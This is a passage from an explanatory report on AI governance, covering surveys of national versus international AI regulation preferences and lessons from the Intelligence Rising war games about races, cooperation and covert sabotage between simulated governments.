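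Chinese opinion may be less favourable to international rules than American opinion. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international AI regulation to national regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The result is awkward for Beijing's claim to speak for global governance, though Chinese leaders do not need public approval to sign an agreement. Across the whole sample, people who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety than innovation, so another serious accident could increase support for strict rules. It might not increase support for foreign inspectors, since support for international rules came mainly from people who already favoured global cooperation at some cost to sovereignty.

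There is much less evidence about officials. They rarely answer surveys about what they would sign, and what they say in public is partly a bargaining position. War games provide some indirect evidence. The organisers of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies, reviewed 43 sessions held over four years. They concluded that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. In the games that Abecassis watched, the two sides often turned to covert sabotage.

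These results are compatible, because players can need cooperation and still fail to achieve it. Neither set of games can predict what Washington would do. The designers decide how dangerous the simulated AI is, which largely determines whether restraint is the better strategy. Players who give up the American lead in a game also do not have to justify that decision to Congress.
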